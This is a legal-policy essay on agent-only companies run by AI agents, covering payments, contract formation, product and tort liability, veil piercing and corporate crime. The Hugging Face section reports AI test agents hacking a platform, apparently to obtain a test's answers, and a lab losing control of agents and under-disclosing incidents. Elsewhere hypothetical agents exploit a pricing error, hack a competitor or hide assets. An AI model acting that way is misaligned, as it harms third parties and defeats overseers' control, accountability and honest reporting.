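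The existing market is much thinner. Ling and colleagues checked the main catalogue of services that accept x402 and found 25,163 listings on Base, which directed payments to only 811 recipients. Only 249 of those recipients had ever earned $10 or more. When they contacted the 910 servers behind the listings, about half still responded with a request for payment. Agents can use x402 to buy data, security checks on code and answers from AI models. These might be enough for a small software business but would not supply a heater factory.

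But a firm whose suppliers accept tokens does not need a bank account, even though the suppliers do. A reseller could rent servers from a large cloud company with its own card, let the firm use them in return for USDC and sell the USDC for dollars. The cloud company and its bank would see only the reseller. A warehouse worker could accept stablecoins and exchange them for dollars to pay the rent. Every dollar payment would still pass through a regulated bank, but none of the accounts would belong to the firm.

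The reseller would be identifiable and have something to lose, so the police or a card network could press it to drop the firm. Whether that worked would depend on how many other resellers there were, as it did for the spammers and their banks. Computing power could be a bottleneck if the firm needed thousands of advanced chips, which few companies can supply. But a firm that sells heaters can manage with a server rented from any of thousands of providers. It would have much more trouble replacing a factory or a warehouse, whose owners are easier to find and have more to lose.

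## Contracts made by agents: who is bound

The factory that makes the heaters and the owner of the warehouse both have contracts with the firm, and can sue it if it doesn't pay. But an AI agent negotiates and accepts the terms for the firm, and perhaps no human ever reads them.

### How a contract forms when no human reads it

Courts ask whether a reasonable person would take one side's words or conduct as an offer and the other side's as an acceptance, and rarely ask what the parties privately thought. A shopper who clicks "I agree" without reading the terms has still agreed to them. An agreement can be enforceable even if no human knows its details, a point Bayern says in *Autonomous Organizations* that he was helped to see by a colleague who did not know his own salary.

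The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, an American model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, applies the same idea to machines. Section 14 allows the electronic agents of two parties to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An electronic agent is a program that can act without a human reviewing the action, a definition broad enough to cover AI agents. Every state except New York has adopted UETA, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The West Virginia Code's *Automated transaction* section, for example, uses the same words as Section 14.

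The official comments on UETA describe a carmaker whose computer orders parts and a supplier whose computer confirms the order and arranges the shipment. Nobody at either company intended that purchase, but under the comments the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machines. UETA also treats a message as received once it enters the recipient's system, even if nobody knows about it. The heater firm therefore couldn't avoid receiving a supplier's notice by having nobody to read it.

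Section 9 of UETA attributes an order to a person if it was "the act of the person". Under the comments, this includes acts of the person's electronic agent, and the order belongs to the person "operating or programing the machine", not to the machine. In 1999 one company often did both. The wording is less clear today for the heater firm, which operates an agent that relies on another company's language model. A court would still almost certainly treat the firm as the buyer, because the firm wanted the thermostats and the model's developer did not.

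The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 covers interstate and foreign commerce, including in New York. Under the act's chapter of the U.S. Code, *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, a contract does not lose its force merely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The code's *Definitions* section lists companies, but not software, as persons. As the law firm Baker McKenzie points out, the act has no test for attribution, so courts have room to decide when attribution is appropriate.

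The *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, adopted in 2024 by the United Nations commission on trade law (UNCITRAL, 2025), gives a more precise answer. It takes effect only in countries that enact it. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". According to the accompanying guide, this is the person with the strongest link to the action, and the guide suggests asking who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A user cannot avoid attribution just because the outcome was unexpected.

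These rules work well when an agent acts for one company. Services like Meow's could make it possible for one agent to run 30 LLCs. If it places an order without naming any of them, the supplier has to prove which one was the buyer. If the agent has left its company and pays from its own wallet, there may be no buyer, because UETA covers only transactions between persons. The supplier would have to show that whoever launched the agent was still using it.

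### A tool or something like an employee

When a human purchasing manager signs a contract for an employer, the law of agency binds the employer to it. Under that law, an agent is a person who has agreed to act under the control of another, called the principal. The principal is bound by contracts within the agent's actual or apparent authority. Actual authority covers what the principal has allowed the agent to do, and apparent authority covers what outsiders reasonably believe the principal has allowed, based on the principal's own words or conduct.

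Software fits this scheme badly because it cannot consent to the relationship or owe the principal any duties. It also has no assets with which to compensate a supplier if it exceeds its authority, as a human manager may have to do. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that American judges often follow, therefore treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a 2024 ruling, *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that the supplier of AI screening software was an employer's agent, but the alleged agent was still the company and not its software.

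UETA and the UNCITRAL model law also treat software as a tool. The UNCITRAL guide explains that the drafters avoided the word "decision" in one article so as not to imply that a system has a will of its own. The UETA comments, however, predicted that programs might one day learn from experience and act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts free to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

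To see the difference, take the agent from earlier that was told to spend $400 on thermostats and spent $4,000. If the agent is a tool, the order is the buyer's own, and the buyer must pay unless the law of mistake provides a way out. If courts treat it like an employee, they have to ask whether it had authority:

- If the buyer gave the agent a company email address and had paid for its earlier orders, the supplier could reasonably believe that it had authority. The buyer would have to pay under either approach.
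- If the supplier had seen a signed mandate with a $400 limit, it could not claim to believe that the agent had authority to spend more. Under the tool approach, the buyer would have to prove that the supplier knew the order was a mistake, and the mandate would be good evidence.
- If the supplier knew only what the agent had told it, there would be no apparent authority, because that has to come from the principal's own conduct. The supplier would lose and could not recover anything from the software. Under the tool approach it would probably win.

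The tool approach is better for outsiders because it makes the company bear the risk of software it chose to use. Bayern also considers agency law unsuitable for software. The choice may matter less for an agent-only firm. If the heater firm's operating agreement commits it to buy whatever its agent orders, the agent has actual authority for every purchase.

Courts have had few chances to choose between the approaches. In a 2026 overview, Baker McKenzie found few American laws or rulings that explicitly mention AI agents. In one recent case, an online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser agent that used customers' accounts, and a federal court provisionally barred the agent from the marketplace's website. The court did not accept that a customer's permission to use the site automatically extended to the agent. The order is on hold during an appeal. If it is upheld, an agent might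 have full authority from its own company but no right to use the website where it is meant to trade.

### The airline's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights for about C$1,630 and applied in time. The airline refused his claim because its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

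Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

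The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The ruling is often taken to mean that a chatbot's promise binds the company, but the tribunal did not find that the chatbot had made a contract for a refund. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might defeat a claim for negligent misrepresentation, whereas careful testing is no defence to a claim for breach of contract.

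Moffatt also sued a large company, Air Canada, which answered the claim and could pay. A passenger with the same complaint against a travel firm run only by AI agents could win on the same reasoning and never collect the money.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (Singapore Court of Appeal, 2020) concerns a contract that two programs made at an absurd price. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update them in the program that placed most of the orders keeping its market active. The program lost access to outside prices, and few orders were left on the market. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans, so it automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

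That price came from B2C2, a trading company. Its director Maxime Boonen had written its trading program to use a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when there were too few orders to calculate a normal one. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether in 13 trades at roughly 250 times that rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

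Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake and that B2C2 could not take advantage of it. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a basic term and the other actually knew about the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party should have known and behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they had happened.

The court therefore examined what Boonen knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. Quoine could have had a defence if Boonen had expected only a mistaken buyer to accept his price and had set it to exploit that buyer, or if he had later learned of the fault and left the program running to profit from it. The judges accepted that he had chosen the price mainly to keep the program working and protect B2C2 from unexpected events. He emailed Quoine about a "major" database breakdown,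 but only on the morning after the trades.

The court also found that the buyers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, but had not been mistaken about the price. Such an assumption does not make a contract void, so Quoine was liable for cancelling the trades. Four of the five judges agreed, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). The fifth, Jonathan Mance, would have let the cancellation stand because he thought a reasonable trader who learned of such prices would have recognised a serious error at once.

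The majority's approach works for a program like B2C2's, which always gives the same output for the same input. Boonen's intentions explain the price of 10 bitcoin because he put that number into the program. The intentions of the people behind an AI agent would explain much less about prices the agent sets itself. The people who trained the heater firm's language model have never heard of the firm, and the firm's founder may have told the agent only to make money. The Singapore Court of Appeal repeatedly tied its reasoning to deterministic programs, so it did not settle how the law should treat contracts made by AI agents.

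### Two agent-only firms and a missing zero

Suppose the heater firm buys thermostats from another agent-only firm. The usual price is $40 each, but the seller's agent drops a zero and offers them at $4. The heater firm's agent orders 5,000, and the seller's agent confirms. The order comes to $20,000 instead of $200,000. A day later, another of the seller's agents notices the error and stops the shipment.

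Under UETA the two companies have a contract, even though no human knew about it. If the heater firm has to buy the thermostats elsewhere for $200,000, it can sue the seller for the extra $180,000. If the thermostats had already shipped, the seller could sue to cancel the sale. In either case the parties are the two companies. The agents cannot sue, and neither the dock worker nor the seller's owner made the contract personally.

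The seller's best defence is mistake. UETA lets an individual withdraw an order after a slip that a website gave no chance to correct, but no individual made this slip. If the firms had agreed on a check for unusual prices and only the heater firm had skipped it, the seller could cancel. Otherwise UETA leaves the matter to the ordinary law of mistake. In most of the United States, that law lets the seller cancel if the error was serious, the seller had not accepted the risk of it and the buyer had reason to know of it.

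The court must then decide what the heater firm had reason to know. The dock worker knew nothing about thermostats. The agent's logs might show that it had identified the price as an error and ordered as many thermostats as it could before anyone corrected the price. If a human buyer had done this, agency law would normally treat the buyer's knowledge as the company's. But software is not an agent in law, and under the tool approach it has no knowledge to attribute to the company. The same approach that helped suppliers hold a company to its orders could therefore help the company keep an unfair bargain.

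| Rule | What the court asks | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority in *Quoine* | Did the programmer, or whoever ran the program, know of this kind of mistake and mean to exploit it? | The $4 price stands, unless the logs count as the firm's knowledge |
| American law of mistake | Did the buyer have reason to know? | The seller can probably cancel, because the price was a tenth of the usual one |
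| Article 8 of the UNCITRAL model law | Could the seller reasonably have expected its system to do this, and should the buyer have known that it did not? | The heater firm probably cannot rely on the $4 price |

Article 8 is optional, and the parties can agree to exclude it. It suits agent-only firms better than the majority's test in *Quoine* because a court can ask what a reasonable buyer would have noticed, without having to examine a human's state of mind. UNCITRAL considered a general rule on the state of mind behind a system's actions but left the question to judges. Delaware's draft law would instead create presumptions about what an AI manager knows and intends. The example of agent-only firms supports Bayern's argument that private law should generally pay much less attention to intent.

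The winner gets a judgment against a company. To enforce it, a court officer can seize thermostats from a warehouse, and a judge can order a bank to hand over the losing firm's money. If the firm has already sold the goods and moved the proceeds to a wallet, the judgment may be worth nothing. A judge can normally threaten a company's managers with fines or jail if they defy a court order, but that may not work here because the manager is software and the only director is a dock worker in another country.

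### Asking for a human's promise

Under contract law, a supplier can sue the company an agent was acting for, but it can sue a human only if a human also made a promise. A careful supplier, like a payment processor, can ask for a personal guarantee before it ships on credit. A guarantor who could lose their house would be identifiable and would have a good reason to find out what the firm was buying, so they would come closer to passing the five tests than the registered director.

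But nothing in UETA or the UNCITRAL model law requires a supplier to ask. While drafting the model law, UNCITRAL considered requiring companies to disclose information about their systems. Delegates mentioned identifying who deploys a system and warning people that they are dealing with one. The final text leaves such duties to other laws. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms that businesses could put in their contracts (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026), but the European Law Institute has not yet approved them.

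Suppliers ask for guarantees when they expect trouble collecting payment. A human seller might become suspicious if nobody at the heater firm ever answers the phone. A seller's agent may routinely deal with such customers, and would ask for a human guarantor only if its instructions or its experience of bad debts led it to. As more suppliers hand their sales to agents, this informal check could become less common even if the law doesn't change.

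### Contracts that execute themselves

The heater firm could reduce its need for courts by putting a contract into code. It might lock $20,000 in stablecoins in a smart contract that pays the seller when a courier's tracking system reports delivery. The UNCITRAL model law would recognise this arrangement, including terms that depend on changing data such as a market price. The guide warns that the code is not always the contract, since the parties may have written their terms elsewhere and used the code only to carry out the payment.

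Automatic payment protects the seller from a buyer that refuses to pay, but makes errors harder to correct. If the courier's system wrongly reports delivery, the seller gets the money, and the heater firm has to sue to recover it. In *Quoine*, too, software had already moved the bitcoin when the dispute began, but Quoine could move it back because it ran the exchange. A smart contract on a public blockchain may have no operator who can reverse a payment, so a court would have to order the seller to repay the money or ask the stablecoin's issuer to freeze it.

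The firms could also agree to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a judge. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty under which their courts enforce foreign arbitration awards with few exceptions. Hearings are usually private, and many arbitration rules let a company appear without a lawyer, so an agent-only firm could do without the human lawyer it would need in an American court. Kleros, an online arbitration service, picks jurors from people who have deposited its tokens, and a smart contract can pay out the disputed money according to their vote. With such a service, two agent-only firms could make a contract, perform it and settle a dispute over it without dealing with a court or a bank.

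This works only for money that the firms have locked up in advance. If the heater firm owes $180,000 and the smart contract holds $20,000, the seller needs a court to turn the award into a judgment before it can seize the rest. An arbitrator also has no power over people who never agreed to arbitration, so a neighbour whose house burned down in the same fire as the customer's kitchen could still sue the heater firm in court.

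## Harm caused by agents: who pays and who is punished

The neighbour whose house burned down never made a contract with the heater firm. Her claim falls under tort law, which makes people and companies pay for harm they wrongly cause to others, including strangers. Suppose the fire did $400,000 of damage, and the cause was wiring that the firm's AI agent had chosen. She has several possible defendants:

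| Defendant | Route | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The heater firm | Negligence or product liability | It may have no money |
| Its owner or director | Their own negligence, or veil piercing | The dock worker has no money either |
| The deployer, meaning whoever set the agent to work | Negligence in instructing or supervising the agent | She has to find them |
| The developer of the AI model | Negligence, defective design or failure to warn | She has to link the model to the fire |
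| The factory, warehouse or online marketplace | Product liability | The rules differ from place to place |

### The company that sold the heater

A defendant is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and this harms someone. Most claims against companies rely on vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit at work. If a human engineer skips a safety test and someone is harmed as a result, the victim can prove the engineer's mistake and collect from the employer. Software is not an employee and cannot commit a legal wrong, so a victim probably cannot rely on vicarious liability when an AI agent makes the same mistake.

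She could instead argue that the heater firm itself was careless. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to examine how a company chose its AI supplier, tested the agent, monitored its output and kept humans involved. The heater firm did none of this. But the standard of care depends partly on what similar companies do. Frankfurt Kurnit expects the standard to become stricter as good practices spread, but it could also loosen, because if most heater sellers ran without people, a judge might no longer consider it careless to leave an agent unmonitored.

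Product liability suits the neighbour better. In most American states, a business that sells a defective product is liable for the injuries it causes, even if it was careful. When the design is faulty, courts often ask whether a safer design was feasible. Liability doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind, so it makes little difference that the firm has no employees.

The factory is usually liable too, and it has buildings and machines that a court can seize. Courts disagree about whether online marketplaces are liable for defective products sold through them. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court let a woman sue Amazon over a laptop battery that exploded and burned her. The seller, a Hong Kong company trading under a made-up name, had not appeared in court. A year later, in *Amazon v. McMillan*, the Texas Supreme Court ruled that Amazon was not the seller of goods it stored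 and shipped but never owned.

### The owner and the director

Limited liability does not protect owners from claims over their own wrongs. If a founder switched off the agent's safety checks to save money, the neighbour could sue the founder for negligence without piercing the corporate veil. The case is harder if the founder only told the agent to make money, because the neighbour would have to show that the founder could have foreseen something like a fire.

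The dock worker could not defend himself by saying he knew nothing about the company. In *Francis v. United Jersey Bank* (1981), the New Jersey Supreme Court held the estate of an elderly widow liable for more than $10 million because directors have to keep themselves informed. She had been a director of her family's insurance brokerage while her sons took millions of dollars of clients' money, and she had never read the accounts that would have shown it.

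That brokerage held its clients' money, so its director owed unusually strong duties to outsiders. Directors of an ordinary company owe their duties mainly to the company, so a bankruptcy trustee would probably have to bring the claim against the dock worker. He has no savings, so the trustee would have little reason to sue.

### Developers and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to obtain the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026). OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible, according to a Reuters report cited in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026).

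California sued OpenAI on 16 November, after the Hugging Face hack. The state alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, and wants court orders, any profits from the alleged violations and $2,500 for each violation. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The state argues that the hack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

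A legal advocacy group sued OpenAI in September under California's computer-access law, seeking an injunction but no damages (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, argues that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Lopez contrasts OpenAI's agents with an agent that has copied itself to a rented server and controls its own wallet, though nobody has yet documented such an agent. The contrast is useful, but so far the lawsuit shows only that a state can find a defendant with money. It is too recent to show that liability works.

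OpenAI built and ran the agents, so it cannot blame a customer. If the heater firm had rented its model from a developer, the developer could argue that the firm had misused it. The neighbour might answer that the agent was defective because it did not require human approval for dangerous decisions, or that the developer had not warned customers about this. The developer's contract may put all responsibility on the heater firm, but Frankfurt Kurnit points out that such terms do not bind outsiders like the neighbour.

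The words people use for these incidents may also affect who pays. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who focus on the behaviour of "rogue" agents could build the company's defence for it. They want investigators to examine how managers designed the tests.

Porcaro proposes treating advanced AI as ultrahazardous, a category that American courts have long applied to activities such as blasting. Anyone who carries out such an activity must pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were. The proposal fits agents being tested for their hacking skills, but it fits an agent that orders stock less well, because courts usually reserve the category for uncommon activities that remain very dangerous even with reasonable care.

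U.S. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since January 2026, California Civil Code section 1714.46, added by AB 316, has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The wording covers the heater firm, the founder who launched the agent and the developer of the model.

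The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, found no defendant who had successfully used the argument that the statute bars. It cited Air Canada's chatbot defence as one failed attempt. Two business groups worried that the bill would also exclude relevant evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final text lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

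The neighbour therefore still has to prove the rest of her case. The developer can't argue that "the agent did it", but it can argue that no developer could have foreseen a heater fire, or that the firm should have checked the wiring. When an agent is as unpredictable as the heater firm's, the foreseeability argument may give the developer much of the protection that the banned defence would have. AB 316 also doesn't help her collect from a company with an empty account.

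### European product liability

The neighbour could sue more defendants if she lived in France. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and makes manufacturers liable for defects whether or not they were careless. A company that sells a product under its own name counts as the manufacturer, so the heater firm would count as one even though a factory built the heater.

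Because the heater firm is American, the directive also makes its importer and any authorised representative in the EU liable. If there is neither, liability falls on the fulfilment company, a business that does at least two of storing, packing, addressing and dispatching the goods. If the neighbour cannot identify any of these, a shop that sold the heater becomes liable unless it names one of them, or its own supplier, within a month. Under certain conditions, the same applies to an online marketplace.

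Holding fulfilment companies liable for harm caused by the goods they store is one of the stronger controls on agent-only firms. A fulfilment company in Lyon could lose its warehouse if it were held liable, so it has a reason to find out who is behind the heaters before it stores them. It could refuse to work with a firm that has no human contact or no insurance.

The directive also helps victims prove their claims. If the neighbour presents a plausible case, a court can order the heater firm to disclose its records. If the firm fails to disclose them, the court presumes the heater was defective, so an agent-only firm could not gain from ignoring the order.

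Software counts as a product, so the neighbour could also claim that the agent was defective. Courts must consider the effects of a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. A developer that controls its software's updates stays responsible for defects they introduce. It can still escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available. The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business, so the neighbour might have no developer to sue if the heater firm runs such a model.

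Under the directive, only humans can claim, and only for death, injury, or damage to private data or to property that they do not use exclusively for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive does not cover purely financial losses caused by an agent. A supplier that an agent-only firm had tricked out of $180,000 could not use it to recover the money.

The supplier might have benefited from a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022. It would have let courts demand evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it did not expect governments to agree. Each country's tort law therefore still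 governs claims based on fault, as Baker McKenzie explains.

Members of the European Parliament argued about the withdrawal again in October 2026. Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member said the EU's AI Act was enough, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Why a company with few assets takes too little care

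Liability should also prevent fires, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid it. The legal economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) why this incentive fails for companies with few assets.

Let p be the chance of an accident, D the damage it would do and A the company's assets. The victims' expected loss is p × D. But the company cannot pay more than it has, so its expected cost is p × min(D, A), where min(D, A) is the smaller of D and A. A company that cares only about its money will take a precaution only if the precaution costs less than p × min(D, A).

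Suppose better wiring would cost $1 million and remove a 30 percent chance of fires that do $10 million of damage. The wiring is clearly worth buying, because it prevents an expected loss of $3 million. Whether the company buys it depends on its assets:

| Company's assets | Expected payment without the better wiring | Does the wiring pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | $0.15 million | No |
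| $2 million | $0.6 million | No |
| $3.33 million | $1 million | Break-even |
| $10 million or more | $3 million | Yes |

The company needs about $3.3 million before the wiring pays for itself, because 30 percent of that is $1 million. Raising the damages a court can award would not change this. If the fires did $50 million of damage, a company with $0.5 million would still expect to pay only $0.15 million.

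Small companies run by humans have the same problem, but an engineer who approves dangerous wiring risks their career. The heater firm's agent has no career to lose, though it might still refuse to ship the heaters if its developer had trained it to avoid harming people. The neighbour's safety would then depend on that training, because the threat of a lawsuit would add almost no protection.

### One business split into many companies

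An owner can reduce A deliberately by dividing a business into small companies. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian sued after a New York taxi ran him down. The company that owned the taxi had only two, and carried the minimum insurance state law required, $10,000 per taxi. William Carlton was a shareholder in ten such companies, which allegedly shared their financing, supplies, repairs, employees and garages.

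The pedestrian wanted Carlton to pay personally, but New York's highest court found his complaint inadequate. It said that if the ten companies were really one business, the pedestrian might recover from the whole group. To hold Carlton liable, he had to show that Carlton was using the companies to run his own personal business. The majority added that if $10,000 was too little insurance, the legislature should raise the minimum. A dissenting judge would have held shareholders liable when they deliberately gave a company too little money to cover accidents that were certain to happen. The courts later let the pedestrian proceed with an amended complaint.

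Carlton had to manage the paperwork of ten companies. An AI agent could keep separate accounts and minutes for 30 heater companies, each with $5,000, at almost no cost. That would remove some of the usual grounds for piercing the veil, such as sloppy records and mixed funds. But if the agent paid everyone from one wallet, a court could easily treat the 30 companies as one business. The neighbour would then have $150,000 to claim against, still far less than her loss.

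*Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991), a study by the law professor Robert Thompson, found that courts had pierced the veil in about 40 percent of roughly 1,600 American decisions. They did so less often for accident victims than for people who had made contracts with the company. Thompson could count only disputes that led to a reported decision, so the figure is weak evidence of how a typical claim would turn out. Piercing the veil also doesn't help a claimant if the only person behind it is the dock worker.

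In *The Death of Liability* (1996), LoPucki predicted much more broadly that most companies would become able to avoid paying for the harm they cause. He argued that liability depends on courts being able to seize property, and that any company can arrange to own very little. One company can own the valuable equipment and lease it to another that runs the risky business. A company can also pledge its assets to a lender, who then gets paid before any accident victim. LoPucki expected computers to make these arrangements cheaper.

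Two other law professors challenged the prediction. James White studied the accounts of American public companies and did not find the growth in secured borrowing that the theory seemed to require. Steven Schwarcz argued that hiding assets through deals with outsiders is usually irrational, because the outsiders charge for taking part. LoPucki replied that a company could use its own affiliates instead.

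White and Schwarcz have been right so far about large companies, which still regularly pay large judgments. But large companies have brands and factories they cannot easily move, and managers who worry about their reputations. The heater firm rents a server, buys from a factory it doesn't own and trades under a name its agent invented. LoPucki's prediction fits such a company much better than it fitted the companies White studied.

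### Ooki DAO

The people behind a business can be worse off if they never register a company. The firm bZeroX offered a form of cryptocurrency trading that American law allows only on registered exchanges. In 2021 its founders handed control of the software to a decentralised autonomous organisation, later named Ooki DAO, whose members voted with tokens. The founders had told members the change would make the business hard for regulators to reach.

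The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) sued Ooki DAO in September 2022. The organisation had no address, no officers and no representative to accept legal papers, so the CFTC sent them through the help chat box on Ooki DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. The judge found that the members knew about the case, partly because they had discussed it in the forum. He still told the CFTC to serve at least one identifiable token holder if it could, and the CFTC served the two founders.

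The court treated Ooki DAO as an unincorporated association of the token holders who voted, so the CFTC could sue it. The DAO lost by default in June 2023 because nobody appeared to defend it, and the judge ordered it to pay $643,542, stop trading and shut down its website.

That judgment was against the organisation and did not order any individual voter to pay. The founders had settled separately for $250,000. In the settlement, the CFTC maintained that members who voted were personally liable for the association's debts, although one commissioner dissented. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), another federal court let customers who had lost money in a hack sue alleged members of the same organisation. The theory was that an unregistered business run for profit is a partnership, whose partners do not have limited liability.

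A founder who launched an agent to sell heaters without forming a company could face a similar claim. If the founder were the only human involved, they would have no partners to share the liability. Registering an LLC for the agent costs little and gives the founder limited liability, so the most careful founders will probably register. The founders of bZeroX, like Roman Storm of Tornado Cash, were easy to find because they had used their own names.

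### Crimes without a guilty employee

American courts have convicted companies for their employees' crimes since *New York Central v. United States* (1909). The prosecutor normally has to prove that an employee committed the crime at work, at least partly to benefit the company. For most serious crimes, the prosecutor must also prove a guilty state of mind, such as knowledge or intent. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed jurors to add together what several employees knew, but the heater firm has no employees whose knowledge jurors could add.

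Suppose the company's agent breaks into a competitor's computers to steal a customer list. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires the defendant to have known the facts that made the access unauthorised. The agent's logs may describe its plan in detail, but the law does not treat software as having knowledge. The dock worker didn't know about the plan, and the founder may not have either.

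Lawyers disagree about how far this protects AI companies. After the attack on Hugging Face, the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the published accounts would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) also quotes Leonard Bailey, a former Justice Department official, who would not bring a charge under the current hacking law because no human told the agents to hack anyone. But the attorney Elimu Kajunju argues that after several such incidents, a company can no longer say it did not know what its agents could do.

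Kajunju's argument is reasonable for a company that keeps running agents after they have attacked others. But knowing that an agent might hack someone is closer to recklessness than to intent, and the hacking law requires intent for many of its offences. The argument is even weaker against the heater firm's founder, who may have launched one agent and never looked at it again.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, leaves this gap open. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage computers illegally, including by employing AI agents. The laws it lists cover identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud. The order helps against a criminal who tells an agent to steal data, but it creates no new crime and does not relax the requirement of a guilty mind, so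 it adds little when the agent itself chose the crime.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would change the mental element required for liability. Developers could face civil and criminal liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of hacking. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a report from Taiwan (葉, 2026), says that operators would be liable only if they knew of the agent's recklessness. Murphy said that executives could go to prison. The bill would make it much easier to prosecute developers, but only for hacking, so it would not cover an agent that defrauded the heater firm's customers.

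The law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposed a broader solution in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), which is to treat a company's algorithms as part of its mind, so that a court could find knowledge or intent in what they do. A jury could then use the agent's logs to convict the heater firm. The approach would remove the advantage a company gains by replacing employees with software, but no American court has adopted it as a general rule.

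Some crimes require no guilty mind. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a national supermarket chain after rats contaminated food in one of its warehouses. He had relied on his staff to deal with the problem, but the Court held him responsible because he had the authority to prevent or correct it. He was fined $250. If heaters came under a similar law, the dock worker's formal power as director might be enough to convict him, though he could argue that he was powerless to prevent the defect. The risk of a conviction could still make people less willing to lend their names for $300.

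Convicting the company may not achieve much. As with damages, the heater firm cannot pay a fine larger than its assets. Under federal sentencing guidelines, judges should take all the net assets of a company that operated mainly for a criminal purpose, and a state can dissolve the company. Neither penalty would deter an agent that could move its money first and register another company. Some scholars propose sanctions aimed at the AI itself. A court could order a hosting company to switch off the agent's server, which would at least stop that copy of the agent.

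### Insurance and minimum capital

A legislature could require every agent-only firm to carry liability insurance, as most American states require of drivers. The insurer would pay the victim when the firm could not, and the premium could restore the firm's reason to take care.

In the wiring example, an insurer that covered the full $10 million would have to charge at least $3 million to a firm with the cheap wiring. A firm with the better wiring would pay almost nothing for this risk, so spending $1 million on that wiring would save it $3 million in premiums. A firm that could raise neither sum could not legally sell heaters.

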